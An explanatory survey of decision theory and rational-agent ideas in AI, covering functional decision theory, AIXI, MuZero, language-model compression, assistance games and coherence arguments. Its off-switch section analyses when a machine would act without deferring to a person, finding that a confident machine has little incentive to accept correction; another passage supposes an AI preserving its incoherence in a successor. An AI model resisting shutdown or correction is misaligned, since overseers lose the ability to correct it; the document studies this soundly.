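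Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of leading to a terrible death, while a policy of taking Right always costs $100. Left has the higher expected utility unless the death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill replies that an agent who knows exactly what the outcome of each option will be should choose the better one, and that any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

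Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who has lost a very favourable bet and now calls it irrational. But the gambler can't withdraw the bet after the dice have fallen, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right. A defender has to hold that the agent should act as if the choice were already made.

The example also depends on whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, which MacAskill did not specify. Another reader pointed out that if it saw no bomb, the agent could adopt the policy "take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb". This policy nearly always avoids both the fee and the bomb, and updateless decision theory then gives the same answer as MacAskill. The disagreement remains only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

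### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by arguing that its followers end up with more. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people one compares. Among people who have already received a blackmail threat, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Refusers do better only if one also counts people who were never threatened.

For any algorithm, someone can also design an environment that penalizes it. If every follower of functional decision theory is fined, followers of causal decision theory will be richer, and fining the causal agents instead would reverse the result. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor's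 response depends only on which boxes people take, whatever their reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and fines anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. This rule depends only on behaviour, but the functional agent always pays the fine, while other agents may escape it. Putnam's diagonal sequence defeats a predictor in much the same way, by containing a copy of it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the rule unfair and would rather compare how each agent does against its own copy, but they don't know a general way to convert unfair problems into fair ones.

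Causal decision theorists can use the definition of fairness to defend their own view. Schwarz notes that they don't regard Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. He concludes that nobody has a neutral definition of fairness under which functional decision theory always wins.

He also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to do badly even though no one punishes the agent for following it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. The man follows it too, and reasons that if its output were "don't have children", he would probably never have been born. He therefore has children and is miserable, while someone following causal decision theory in the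 same position stays childless and happy.

Demski makes the claim of superiority precise by restricting it to single-player game trees, where the result depends only on the player's policy and chance. A policy is best if it has the highest expected utility under the prior, and an updateless agent chooses that policy. This follows from the definitions, as does AIXI's top score on the Legg-Hutter measure. A causal decision theorist can accept it and still deny that the best policy determines which act is rational.

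### Actions, policies and physical agents

In *Meta-theory of rationality*, a series of posts, Cole Wyeth separates three kinds of theory:

- An *action theory* is about the best action to take. Causal decision theory, AIXI and, loosely, evidential decision theory belong here.
- A *policy theory* is about the best policy when the environment may read the policy directly, as a good predictor does. Functional and updateless decision theory belong here.
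- An *agent theory* is about the best machine to build, given that it is a physical object with limited computing power. Bounded optimality belongs here.

This division helps explain the dispute over fairness. A predictor who fills boxes according to what an agent would do responds to the agent's policy. Someone who fines agents for using a particular algorithm responds to how they compute their policies, so two agents with identical policies can receive different payoffs. An agent that uses the algorithm is fined whatever its policy, though an engineer could avoid the fine by building a machine that runs a different algorithm.

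It also fits MacAskill's complaint that functional decision theory and its supposed rivals are "not playing the same game", since causal and evidential decision theory assess acts directly. But it doesn't settle whether rationality concerns acts or decision procedures. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) maintains that decision theories concern which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A reader objected that this wins the argument by definition.

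Wyeth thinks functional decision theory is correct within its domain but outperforms causal decision theory in very few problems, unless the agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly. He expects the logical connection between agents' choices to weaken quickly in more complex systems that aren't identical.

### Cooperation between players with limited memory

Limits on agents can also change which procedure is best, even when no agent predicts another. Neyman (1985) showed in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that players with limited memory can cooperate in a game of known length, where players with unlimited memory would always defect.

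Each player chooses an *automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states, to play the game. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. An automaton that cooperates until the opponent defects, and then defects forever, needs only two states. Suppose each player scores 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator scores 4 while the cooperator scores 0.

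If two of these automata play 100 rounds, both cooperate throughout. A player could gain 1 by defecting only in the last round, but an automaton needs 100 states to count that far. An automaton limited to 99 states can first defect no later than round 99, which gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next. Neither player can then do better by switching automata, so the pair is in equilibrium.

Under Neyman's result, near-cooperation remains possible even if the automata have more states than there are rounds. Roughly, the players start with a long, irregular series of moves that each must follow exactly, and remembering it uses up the states they would need to count rounds. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998), also by Neyman, proves a general version. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs come to include nearly every possible average payoff that gives each player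 at least what they could guarantee themselves. This holds if both automata are allowed at least as many states as there are rounds, and the state limit for one of them grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. In the example, these payoffs include an average close to 3 for each player, but also 1, the result of constant defection.

In his survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman stresses that this explains cooperation without giving up strict utility maximisation. The explanation doesn't require the players to resemble each other, whereas functional agents cooperate in a single round only if they think their choices depend on the same computation. Limiting the machines isn't an unreasonable assumption either, because the number of possible strategies for 100 rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

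The result depends on how the limit works. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who choose the machine with the highest average payoff and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest states. He proved that such players can't end up cooperating, even if the game never ends. If both always cooperate, each can save states by removing the ones that punish defection, and then the other player gains by defecting.

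## How these ideas shaped the design of AI systems

AI developers could have drawn on theories of optimal agents in three ways: to define what the field is trying to build, to choose what a system learns to maximise, or to design how it works inside. Evidence for one kind of influence is not evidence for the others. For example, a developer can train a program to maximise expected reward even if nothing in the finished program calculates an expectation.

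### From logic to the rational agent

Many early AI researchers defined good thinking by logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which describes the world in a form from which the solutions to problems follow, and a heuristic part, which finds those solutions. McCarthy wanted to get the description right first. In an example he gave in 1959, someone sitting at a desk at home has a car there and wants to go to the airport. A machine given these facts and the effects of walking and driving should be able to deduce that the person can walk to the car and drive to the airport. How long the deduction takes is a separate question, as it is for a calculatively rational agent.

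Allen Newell and Herbert Simon started with heuristics. Their General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. For a traveller trying to reach an airport, the main difference is the distance. Driving would reduce it, but the traveller must first be in the car, so getting to the car becomes the next goal. This method examines only a small share of the possible plans, and it can miss a plan that begins by moving away from the goal. Newell and Simon also used the program to develop theories of human thinking (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, *(Ir)rationality in AI*, 2023).

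Logic determines which conclusions are valid, but not which are worth drawing. From "it is raining" a reasoner can infer "it is raining or it is Tuesday", and endless similar sentences. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, summed up the only guidance available from logic as "If it's sound, do it!" Similarly, a goal doesn't rank the outcomes that satisfy it. The goal "deliver the parcel by noon" doesn't determine whether a dented parcel at eleven is better than an intact one at five to twelve, whereas a utility function does.

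Doyle surveyed a growing literature that used probability and utility to fill these gaps. Researchers had used them to reason under uncertainty, to control what a program works on, and to explain why heuristics succeed when they do. He counted Good's work on chess and Anthony Gorry's on medical diagnosis, both from the 1960s, among the few early exceptions to AI researchers' neglect of the subject.

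Doyle did not want programs to calculate expected utilities at every step. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion may make the best choice without comparing any options, and Doyle called such a choice implicitly rational. He wrote that AI researchers normally prefer procedures of this kind because they expect explicit calculation to use more resources. He advocated economic rationality in AI, but mainly as a standard for judging designs and only sometimes as a blueprint for them.

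Generations of students learned this outlook from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. It presents AI as the design of rational agents. A rational agent takes the action it expects to do best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knew. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi relate that the textbook sorts conceptions of AI by whether they concern reasoning or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human or ideal. Russell and Norvig chose ideal behaviour, which makes logical inference only one of the ways to behave well. For example, a person who touches a hot stove does better to pull back by reflex than to deduce that they should.

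The fourth edition (2020) qualifies the definition by stating that perfect rationality is unattainable in complex environments. It discusses limited rationality, which means acting appropriately when there is not time to do all the calculations one would like, but still starts most of its analysis from perfect rationality. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, the textbook also defines calculative rationality, bounded optimality and Simon's bounded rationality.

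The more far-reaching change concerns the performance measure. Russell and Norvig now criticise the assumption that designers can give a machine a complete and correct objective. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine may do more harm by pursuing it. Doyle had already distinguished an artificial agent's preferences from its designer's, noting that they might differ because the designer made a mistake, the code distorted what the designer meant, or the agent changed its preferences with experience.

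### Expected reward and the Markov assumption

Decision theory also supplied the objective of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of

*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …,

where *u*₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. This is expected utility with one particular utility function, the discounted total of rewards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences that an agent already had. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually writes the rewards, so the field took over the formula without the argument that had justified it.

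The formula alone doesn't make learning feasible. Suppose an agent has 4 possible actions and 10 possible percepts at each step. After 10 steps there are 40¹⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁶. A complete history never occurs twice in one lifetime, so the agent can't learn from repetition what usually follows it.

The *Markov assumption*, that the future depends only on the present state and the agent's action, removes this difficulty. With 100 states and 4 actions, the agent needs only 400 estimates, one for each state-action pair, and it can improve an estimate every time that pair recurs. Suppose the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9. If it receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best action it values at 10, it can treat 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 as new evidence about the value of the action it just took, without waiting to see all the later rewards.

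AIXI does not make the Markov assumption, so it covers far more environments, but nobody can run it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) treated AIXI as a notion of optimality that can guide design, much as the minimax principle does. The paper's agent, MC-AIXI, is practical partly because it predicts only from recent history, which restores a version of the Markov assumption.

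Designers also include recent history when a single observation isn't enough to satisfy the assumption. One frame of a video game, for example, doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions in Atari games. It receives the last 8 positions in Go but the last 100 in chess, so that it can predict draws correctly (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). An engineer who knows the game can choose how much history to include, and the learning methods then work roughly as if the assumption were true.

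### Did AIXI inspire MuZero?

People interested in universal agents sometimes describe MuZero as a descendant of AIXI. The resemblance is easy to see. MuZero learns a model of an environment whose rules it doesn't know, searches through possible futures in that model, and picks actions that promise high reward. It has three learned components, all neural networks:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
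- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and which actions look promising.

Before each move, the program uses these networks to simulate many lines of play, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. It favours lines that look promising or that it has examined little, and then tends to play the action it examined most often. Training adjusts the networks so that their predictions match the rewards received, the moves the search favoured and an improved estimate of value. In Atari, this estimate adds the next ten rewards to the search's valuation of the position after them, discounting each by a factor of γ per step of delay. With two steps instead of ten, γ = 0.9, rewards of 0 and 1, and a later valuation of 10, the target would be 0 + 0.9 ×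 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.

This training does not require the hidden state to match the screen or the board. MuZero predicts only rewards, values and good moves, whereas AIXI's mixture predicts every percept. MuZero also has only one model at a time, with no prior that weights rival models by program length. Schrittwieser and colleagues built it on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi, which had to know the rules. They name value prediction networks, a method from 2017, as perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero. Their paper never mentions AIXI, and none of its 49 references is to work by Hutter or Solomonoff. In *MuZero* (2020), DeepMind's account for general readers, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues also trace the program to AlphaZero and AlphaGo.

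David Silver is an author of both the MC-AIXI and MuZero papers. The MuZero paper also cites work by Veness and by Legg, though that work concerns Atari games and how to train programs on them. Both programs use forms of Monte Carlo tree search, and both papers cite a 2006 method by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. This common source explains the similarity in planning without any influence from AIXI. The published record doesn't rule out that AIXI privately inspired MuZero, but it doesn't support that claim either.

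AIXI and MuZero also explore for different reasons. AIXI tries an uncertain action if the information it expects to gain is worth more than the reward it expects to give up. During training, MuZero picks its Atari actions partly at random, with the randomness declining on a fixed schedule. With this method, it reached a median score of 2,041 per cent across 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100. The previous best program had a median of 1,921 per cent. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, MuZero scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753 points.

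MuZero is one of the clearer examples of a system that compares the expected results of possible actions while it runs. In Go, increasing its thinking time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move raised its Elo rating by more than 1,000 points. A player with a 1,000-point lead is expected to win more than 99 per cent of the time. In Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. The program played well there even when it followed the network's first suggestion, so training had already given the network most of the benefit of planning.

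According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero influenced later work on learning from recorded data, on environments that involve chance, and on more complex sets of actions.

### Why predicting text amounts to compressing it

Language models are first trained on a different objective. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its penalty, called the *log loss*, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6.

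The total loss is also roughly the length in bits of a code for the text. The probability of the whole text is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, gives every possible text its own segment of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as the text's probability, and stores a binary number that falls in the right segment. Picking out a segment of width 1/64 takes about 6 binary digits. In general, the code for a whole text is at most about two bits longer than the total loss. Someone with the same model can recover the text from the number. If a better model gave each token a probability of 1/2, the code would take about 3 bits. So training a model to lower its log loss is the same as training it to compress text into fewer bits.

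Solomonoff's mixture is attractive because of its dominance, which can be expressed as a limit on code length. A predictor with weight *w* in a mixture can beat the mixture by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, however long the text. If 1,024 predictors have equal weights, the limit is 10 bits. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound holds on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from.

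In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested language models as compressors. They combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, and used the combination to compress other kinds of data.

| Data | Chinchilla | Specialised format |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of photographs | 43.4% of original size | 58.5% (PNG) |
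| Recorded speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

The percentages do not include the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save on a one-gigabyte data set, so PNG would do better on images if the model had to be sent with the data. The result is still striking, because a model trained mostly on text could pick up the regularities of images and sound from a short stretch of data. This is evidence of a general ability to predict, which Solomonoff's theory idealises.

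### Training a network to imitate Solomonoff

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues pursued the link with Solomonoff more directly in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs, ran them for a limited time on a universal machine, and trained neural networks to predict the output. A network gets the lowest possible average loss if it bases its predictions on all the programs that fit the sequence so far, weighting each by how likely it was to be generated. This is Solomonoff's method with a time limit, so training to lower the loss moves the network closer to it. The networks included transformers, the design behind current language models. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned from program outputs carried over to other prediction tasks.

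Nobody can measure how close these networks came to Solomonoff's predictions, because nobody can compute those predictions. The experiment shows that training can move a network towards one time-limited version of the ideal. It doesn't show whether ordinary language models resemble that version, since they train mostly on text written by people, which differs from the output of random programs.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues looked for Solomonoff's preference for simplicity in untrained networks. They used networks that compute functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, set the parameters at random many times, and recorded which functions resulted. Simple functions turned up far more often than complicated ones, with frequencies that roughly followed 2^(−*K*), where *K* is a function's complexity as measured by a common compression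 algorithm. By this rule, a function that is simpler by 10 bits should appear about a thousand times as often. They suggest that networks learn well because real data tend to be simple too, and they see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction.

Sterkenburg finds the bias interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory helps to explain it. The compression algorithm is one of many computable measures of simplicity, and every predictor favours whatever is short in some code. Calling one measure a stand-in for "the" universal measure doesn't help identify which data suit it. He thinks researchers should try to work that out directly for each learning method.

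Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to some version of M, so describing the field as approaching Solomonoff's ideal also means little. The theory might still have motivated particular researchers, which is a matter for historians. Designers might also take from it the advice to approximate M more closely, but Sterkenburg argues that this amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. No approximation that a computer can run keeps M's guarantee, and the theory doesn't determine which approximations work better with limited time.

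The history fits his doubts about advice. Hutter, Veness and Orseau, who developed the theory of AIXI, co-wrote both DeepMind papers, so universal induction clearly inspired that research. But developers had trained language models on log loss for years before these papers appeared. The theory helped explain why log loss works so well and suggested new experiments, but we would need other evidence to show that it led anyone to choose log loss as the objective.

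### The Bitter Lesson

Theory plays a smaller part in another explanation of AI's progress. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power work best in the long run. In his account, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This helped at first, but methods based on search or learning overtook these programs once computers became fast enough. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

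AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaced the rules with a learned model inside its search and still matched AlphaZero's strength. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and another 16 for training.

The lesson counts against building in human expertise about a subject, but not against theory. Search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends, are also the two halves of AIXI. Someone who used AIXI as a guide in 2000 might have chosen the right kind of method, but would not have known which networks to use, how to train them or when computers would be fast enough. Most of the work went into those questions.

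Computing power isn't the whole explanation either. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero for the game *Ms. Pac-Man* that learned action values directly and never searched. With the same network size and amount of training, it improved more slowly than standard MuZero and ended with a much lower score. The comparison covers only one game, but it shows that a better procedure can matter when these factors are held fixed.

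### Machines that are unsure of their objective

Russell's answer to the problem of wrong objectives keeps expected utility but makes the machine uncertain about what to maximise. In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a machine share one payoff, which depends on what the person wants, and only the person knows what that is. The machine assigns probabilities to what the person might want and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. If someone asks for coffee, the machine infers that the person would like some at about the usual price, not that it should get coffee regardless of the consequences.

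The best-known result is about whether such a machine would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) considers a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance its action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance it is worth −8. Being switched off is worth 0.

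- If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The machine does best by deferring to the person. It gains 3.2 because the person prevents the loss it would otherwise risk. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by deferring, so its incentive to accept an off switch comes entirely from its uncertainty.

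The machine's incentive to defer weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 9.2*e*, which is more than the 2.8 from acting at once as long as *e* is below about 35 per cent. A more confident machine defers only to a more reliable person. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.1 and deferring to someone who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth about 9.0, so the machine acts without asking. A machine that is confident and wrong therefore has little incentive to accept correction, although that is when people would most want to correct it.

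Sven Neth raised a more basic objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The machine defers because it values what it can learn from the person's decision. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. But some rivals to expected utility theory allow an agent to turn free information down. Neth adds that even a machine that values learning may not be certain that it will learn what people actually want.

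Whether a machine defers to a person can depend on the decision rule it follows. Suppose a machine can carry on, switch itself off, or let a person decide between the two. Carrying on is certain to be worth 1. Switching off frees the machine's hardware, which is worth 3 if an urgent job is waiting and 0 otherwise, with an even chance of each. The person is right 9 times out of 10 about whether a job is waiting. Deferring to the person has an expected value of 1.85, compared with 1 for carrying on and 1.5 for switching off, so an expected utility maximiser defers. An agent that picks the option with the best worst case carries on without asking, because deferring would be worth 0 if the person switched the machine off when no job was waiting.

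The objection doesn't affect the first example, in which the person judges perfectly, because deferring is then at least as good as either alternative, whatever the action is worth. It does matter with real people, who can be wrong, because the safety argument then depends on the disputed axioms behind expected utility, including independence, and on designers being able to build a machine that satisfies them.

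Assistance games have so far shaped how researchers describe the problem more than how companies train their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage in training chatbots, learns a reward from people's choices between answers, but developers then usually train the model to maximise that reward as though it were the true objective. A machine in an assistance game would remain uncertain about the true objective.

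### Bounded rationality for language-model agents

Bounded rationality has influenced AI less than its history would suggest. Simon helped pioneer both, yet in 2023 Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi were still surprised by how separate the concept had remained from AI. Agents built on language models have given designers a practical reason to use it, since deciding what to do takes these agents computing time and costs money.

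In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) proposes bounded rationality as a foundation for building AI agents. He contrasts an agent with a *process*, the unit in which an operating system runs a program. A process carries out instructions written beforehand, while an agent receives a goal and decides what to do as it goes, often with tools that its designers never fully described to it. An agent can't compare every possible plan, so Foster follows Herbert Simon in expecting it to look for one that is good enough. He suggests judging its decisions in light of the information, time and resources it had when it made them.

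This would change how engineers control costs. An operating system gives a process a fixed limit and stops it when it goes over. Foster describes an agent that watches over a company's cloud computers, notices a fault and starts renting machines and running paid diagnostic tools. The agent has spent the money by the time anyone sees the bill. He wants agents to reason about budgets stated in money, time, tokens or the risk of irreversible damage. Suppose one fault costs the company €500 an hour and another costs €5. Renting a machine for €20 an hour makes sense only for the expensive fault, but a fixed limit of €50 would allow it for both. With a budget tied to the value of the goal, the agent could rent the machine only for the expensive fault, and it could switch to a cheaper plan as the money ran low.

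Foster uses Simon's vocabulary, but a budget of this kind goes beyond satisficing. An agent that weighs the value of a goal against the costs of pursuing it and of deciding is aiming at something close to Good's type II rationality, so it faces the same difficulty of estimating what further thought is worth. Foster offers a way of organising the problem and leaves a formal model of how goals, budgets and plans interact to later research. He also wants software outside the agent to predict its spending and step in before the budget runs out, so that controlling costs does not depend entirely on the agent's reasoning.

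## Will advanced AI systems resemble ideal agents?

Foster's agents would weigh costs against goals because an engineer built them to. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility even if nobody designs them that way. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version of the argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it. It has three steps:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can lead it through a series of trades to a sure loss.
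2. Training and competition remove weaknesses of this kind.
3. Highly capable systems will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility, and knowing this helps people predict what they will do.

Yudkowsky's own conclusion is more cautious. He expects that people will be unable to predict where a sufficiently optimised system will be incoherent.

### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay €1 to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for C and €1, then A for B and €1, then C for A and €1. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with C again, €3 poorer, and the trader can then repeat the same offers.

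This pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers are coming can reason backwards from the last one. If it holds A, it will pay to swap it for C, so accepting A at the second offer would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it keeps B, having paid €1 in total for something it wanted. Philosophers have designed other series of trades that also catch agents that plan ahead, so foresight alone doesn't refute the argument's first step.

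### Do the theorems cover every axiom?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent could violate continuity by preferring A to B and B to C, but refusing to accept any risk of C for a chance of A. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, or to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent gets the safety it pays for, so it suffers no sure loss, though its choices may look strange.

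The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems people cite in this debate don't show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms, so it doesn't show what happens to agents that violate them. Each axiom needs a separate argument, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

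Suppose an agent is choosing between a job in Oslo that pays €60,000, the same job at €59,000, and a job in Rome. It prefers the better-paid Oslo job to the worse-paid one, but has no preference between Rome and either Oslo job. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because if Rome were exactly as good as both Oslo jobs, the Oslo jobs would be equally good. An agent that swaps whenever it has no preference could give up Oslo at €60,000 for Rome, then Rome for Oslo at €59,000, and end up with the same job for €1,000 less.

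Thornley's agent avoids the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid Oslo job, it refuses the worse-paid one. Yet no utility function represents its preferences, because none can give the better-paid Oslo job a higher value than the worse-paid one and also give both the same value as the Rome job.

One reply is that the rule gradually fills in the missing preferences. Once the agent has turned down Oslo at €60,000, it acts as though it preferred Rome to Oslo at €59,000. But the agent had no such preference at the start, and a different history would have produced a different one.

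Another reply is that incomplete preferences can leave an agent worse off even without a money pump. Suppose an agent manages a fleet of lorries and cares about journey times and emissions, but has no rate of exchange between them. It will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One saves 3 hours but adds 1 tonne of emissions, and the other saves 3 tonnes but adds 1 hour. If the agent accepts only changes that make nothing worse, it will refuse both, but committing in advance to accept either would save 1 hour and 1 tonne on average. An agent that values a tonne at anything between a third of an hour and three hours would accept both. Planning can therefore give an agent a reason to move towards complete preferences, although this example requires only a rough rate of exchange.

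### Would training remove the weakness?

Bales also doubts the second step. A money pump, like a Dutch book, does no harm unless someone is able and willing to use it. Coherent preferences give no protection against fraud, threats or traders with better information. Teaching the system about financial markets might do more good than removing cycles from its preferences.

Company boards often decide by majority vote, despite strong commercial pressure to make good decisions. Suppose that, from best to worst, Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle even though each member's are coherent. Boards may keep majority voting because exploitation rarely happens or because voting has other benefits.

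An AI system that helps design its successor may even have a reason to preserve its own incoherence. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to replace C with A, which the original system would regard as a change for the worse.

The comparison with boards may understate the pressure on AI systems to be coherent. Thousands of people can test the same model, and anyone who finds a way to exploit it can use that method on every copy. This supports the weaker claim, which Bales accepts, that optimisation will push AI systems towards coherence, especially where they are likely to meet someone who can exploit them.

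### Any behaviour maximises something

The third step has a different problem. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent's preferences look cyclic, but its trades maximise its utility if it values a banana more than an apple at noon, a carrot more than a banana at one o'clock, and an apple more than a carrot at two. More generally, one can assign a utility of 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else, so knowing that it maximises some utility function gives no information about its behaviour.

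The claim is informative only if one limits what the utility function can depend on. If the agent cares only about the food and money it holds at the end of the day, paying three pennies to get back the apple it started with is a mistake. The prediction then depends on that assumption about the agent's goals, which needs its own evidence. Coherence doesn't make a trading system that values only profit more likely than one that also gives great weight to never lying to a customer, since both can be coherent.

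### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI, each of which describes such systems only partly. Others hope for a single exact theory. In September 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this hope "realism about rationality" and argued against it. Realists, in Ngo's description, expect intelligence to resemble momentum, which has a precise equation and which physicists can prove things about. Fitness is just as important in biology, but it has no simple equation because it depends on the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. Realists also find it natural to think that an ideal decision theory exists, and that contradictory preferences are bad even if they never cause harm.

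A conversation about ethics prompted the essay. Ngo's friend compared accepting a contradiction in one's moral views to accepting an intuition that 51 is prime. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food.

Demski reviewed the essay in early 2020 and called its target "a straw-man of the view it's trying to point at". He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness function, but the theory of evolution still explains a great deal about animals, and Demski hoped for a similar theory of agents. Ngo replied that theorists were mostly studying the limit of perfect rationality, which may make no more sense than perfect fitness. Demski shared some of this doubt but pointed out that logical induction concerns how a limited reasoner improves.

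In a comment written after 2020, Ngo said that his position had shifted dramatically "over the last few years" and that he now held something very close to the view he had criticised. He added that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

The dispute matters for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation known for work on the mathematical foundations of agency. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki article about the debate, reconstructs a case against such work from comments by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah:

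1. Engineers can't build several layers of technology on top of an imprecise theory.
2. Real AI systems will be several layers above any theory of rationality.
3. Theories of rationality will always be imprecise.

Shah's example of a good foundation is a programming language. Someone who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore how the chip adds numbers, because the result is almost always right. Demski replied that a safety argument doesn't need to rest on exact predictions. In computer security, a good argument depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and a rough theory might supply these.

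The wiki article adds that even an exact theory may help little with systems that weren't based on it. This seems a more serious worry for language models than imprecision in the theory, because developers train these models without specifying a decision procedure.

### Three tests for a useful theory

Wyeth judges theories of intelligence by whether they could help anyone build or understand real systems. He proposes three tests:

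- *Robust definitions.* Arbitrary choices in the definition should make little difference. Turing machines pass, because a machine with a one-way tape can compute the same functions as one with a two-way tape.
- *Parameters that can be learned.* An agent should be able to settle whatever the theory leaves open by interacting with the world.
- *A continuous version.* Training should be able to improve the system by small adjustments, as it does with a neural network. Wyeth thinks that optimisation at scale works only in this way, though he isn't sure why.

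He thinks Solomonoff induction passes all three tests. Changing the universal machine adds only a bounded amount to the total error, the mixture learns from data which programs to trust, and training a neural network to predict the next token provides a continuous version. Passing it on the first test is generous, because the added error can be large even though it is bounded. Solomonoff's theory also covers only prediction, not preferences, so its success wouldn't show that AI systems will maximise anything.

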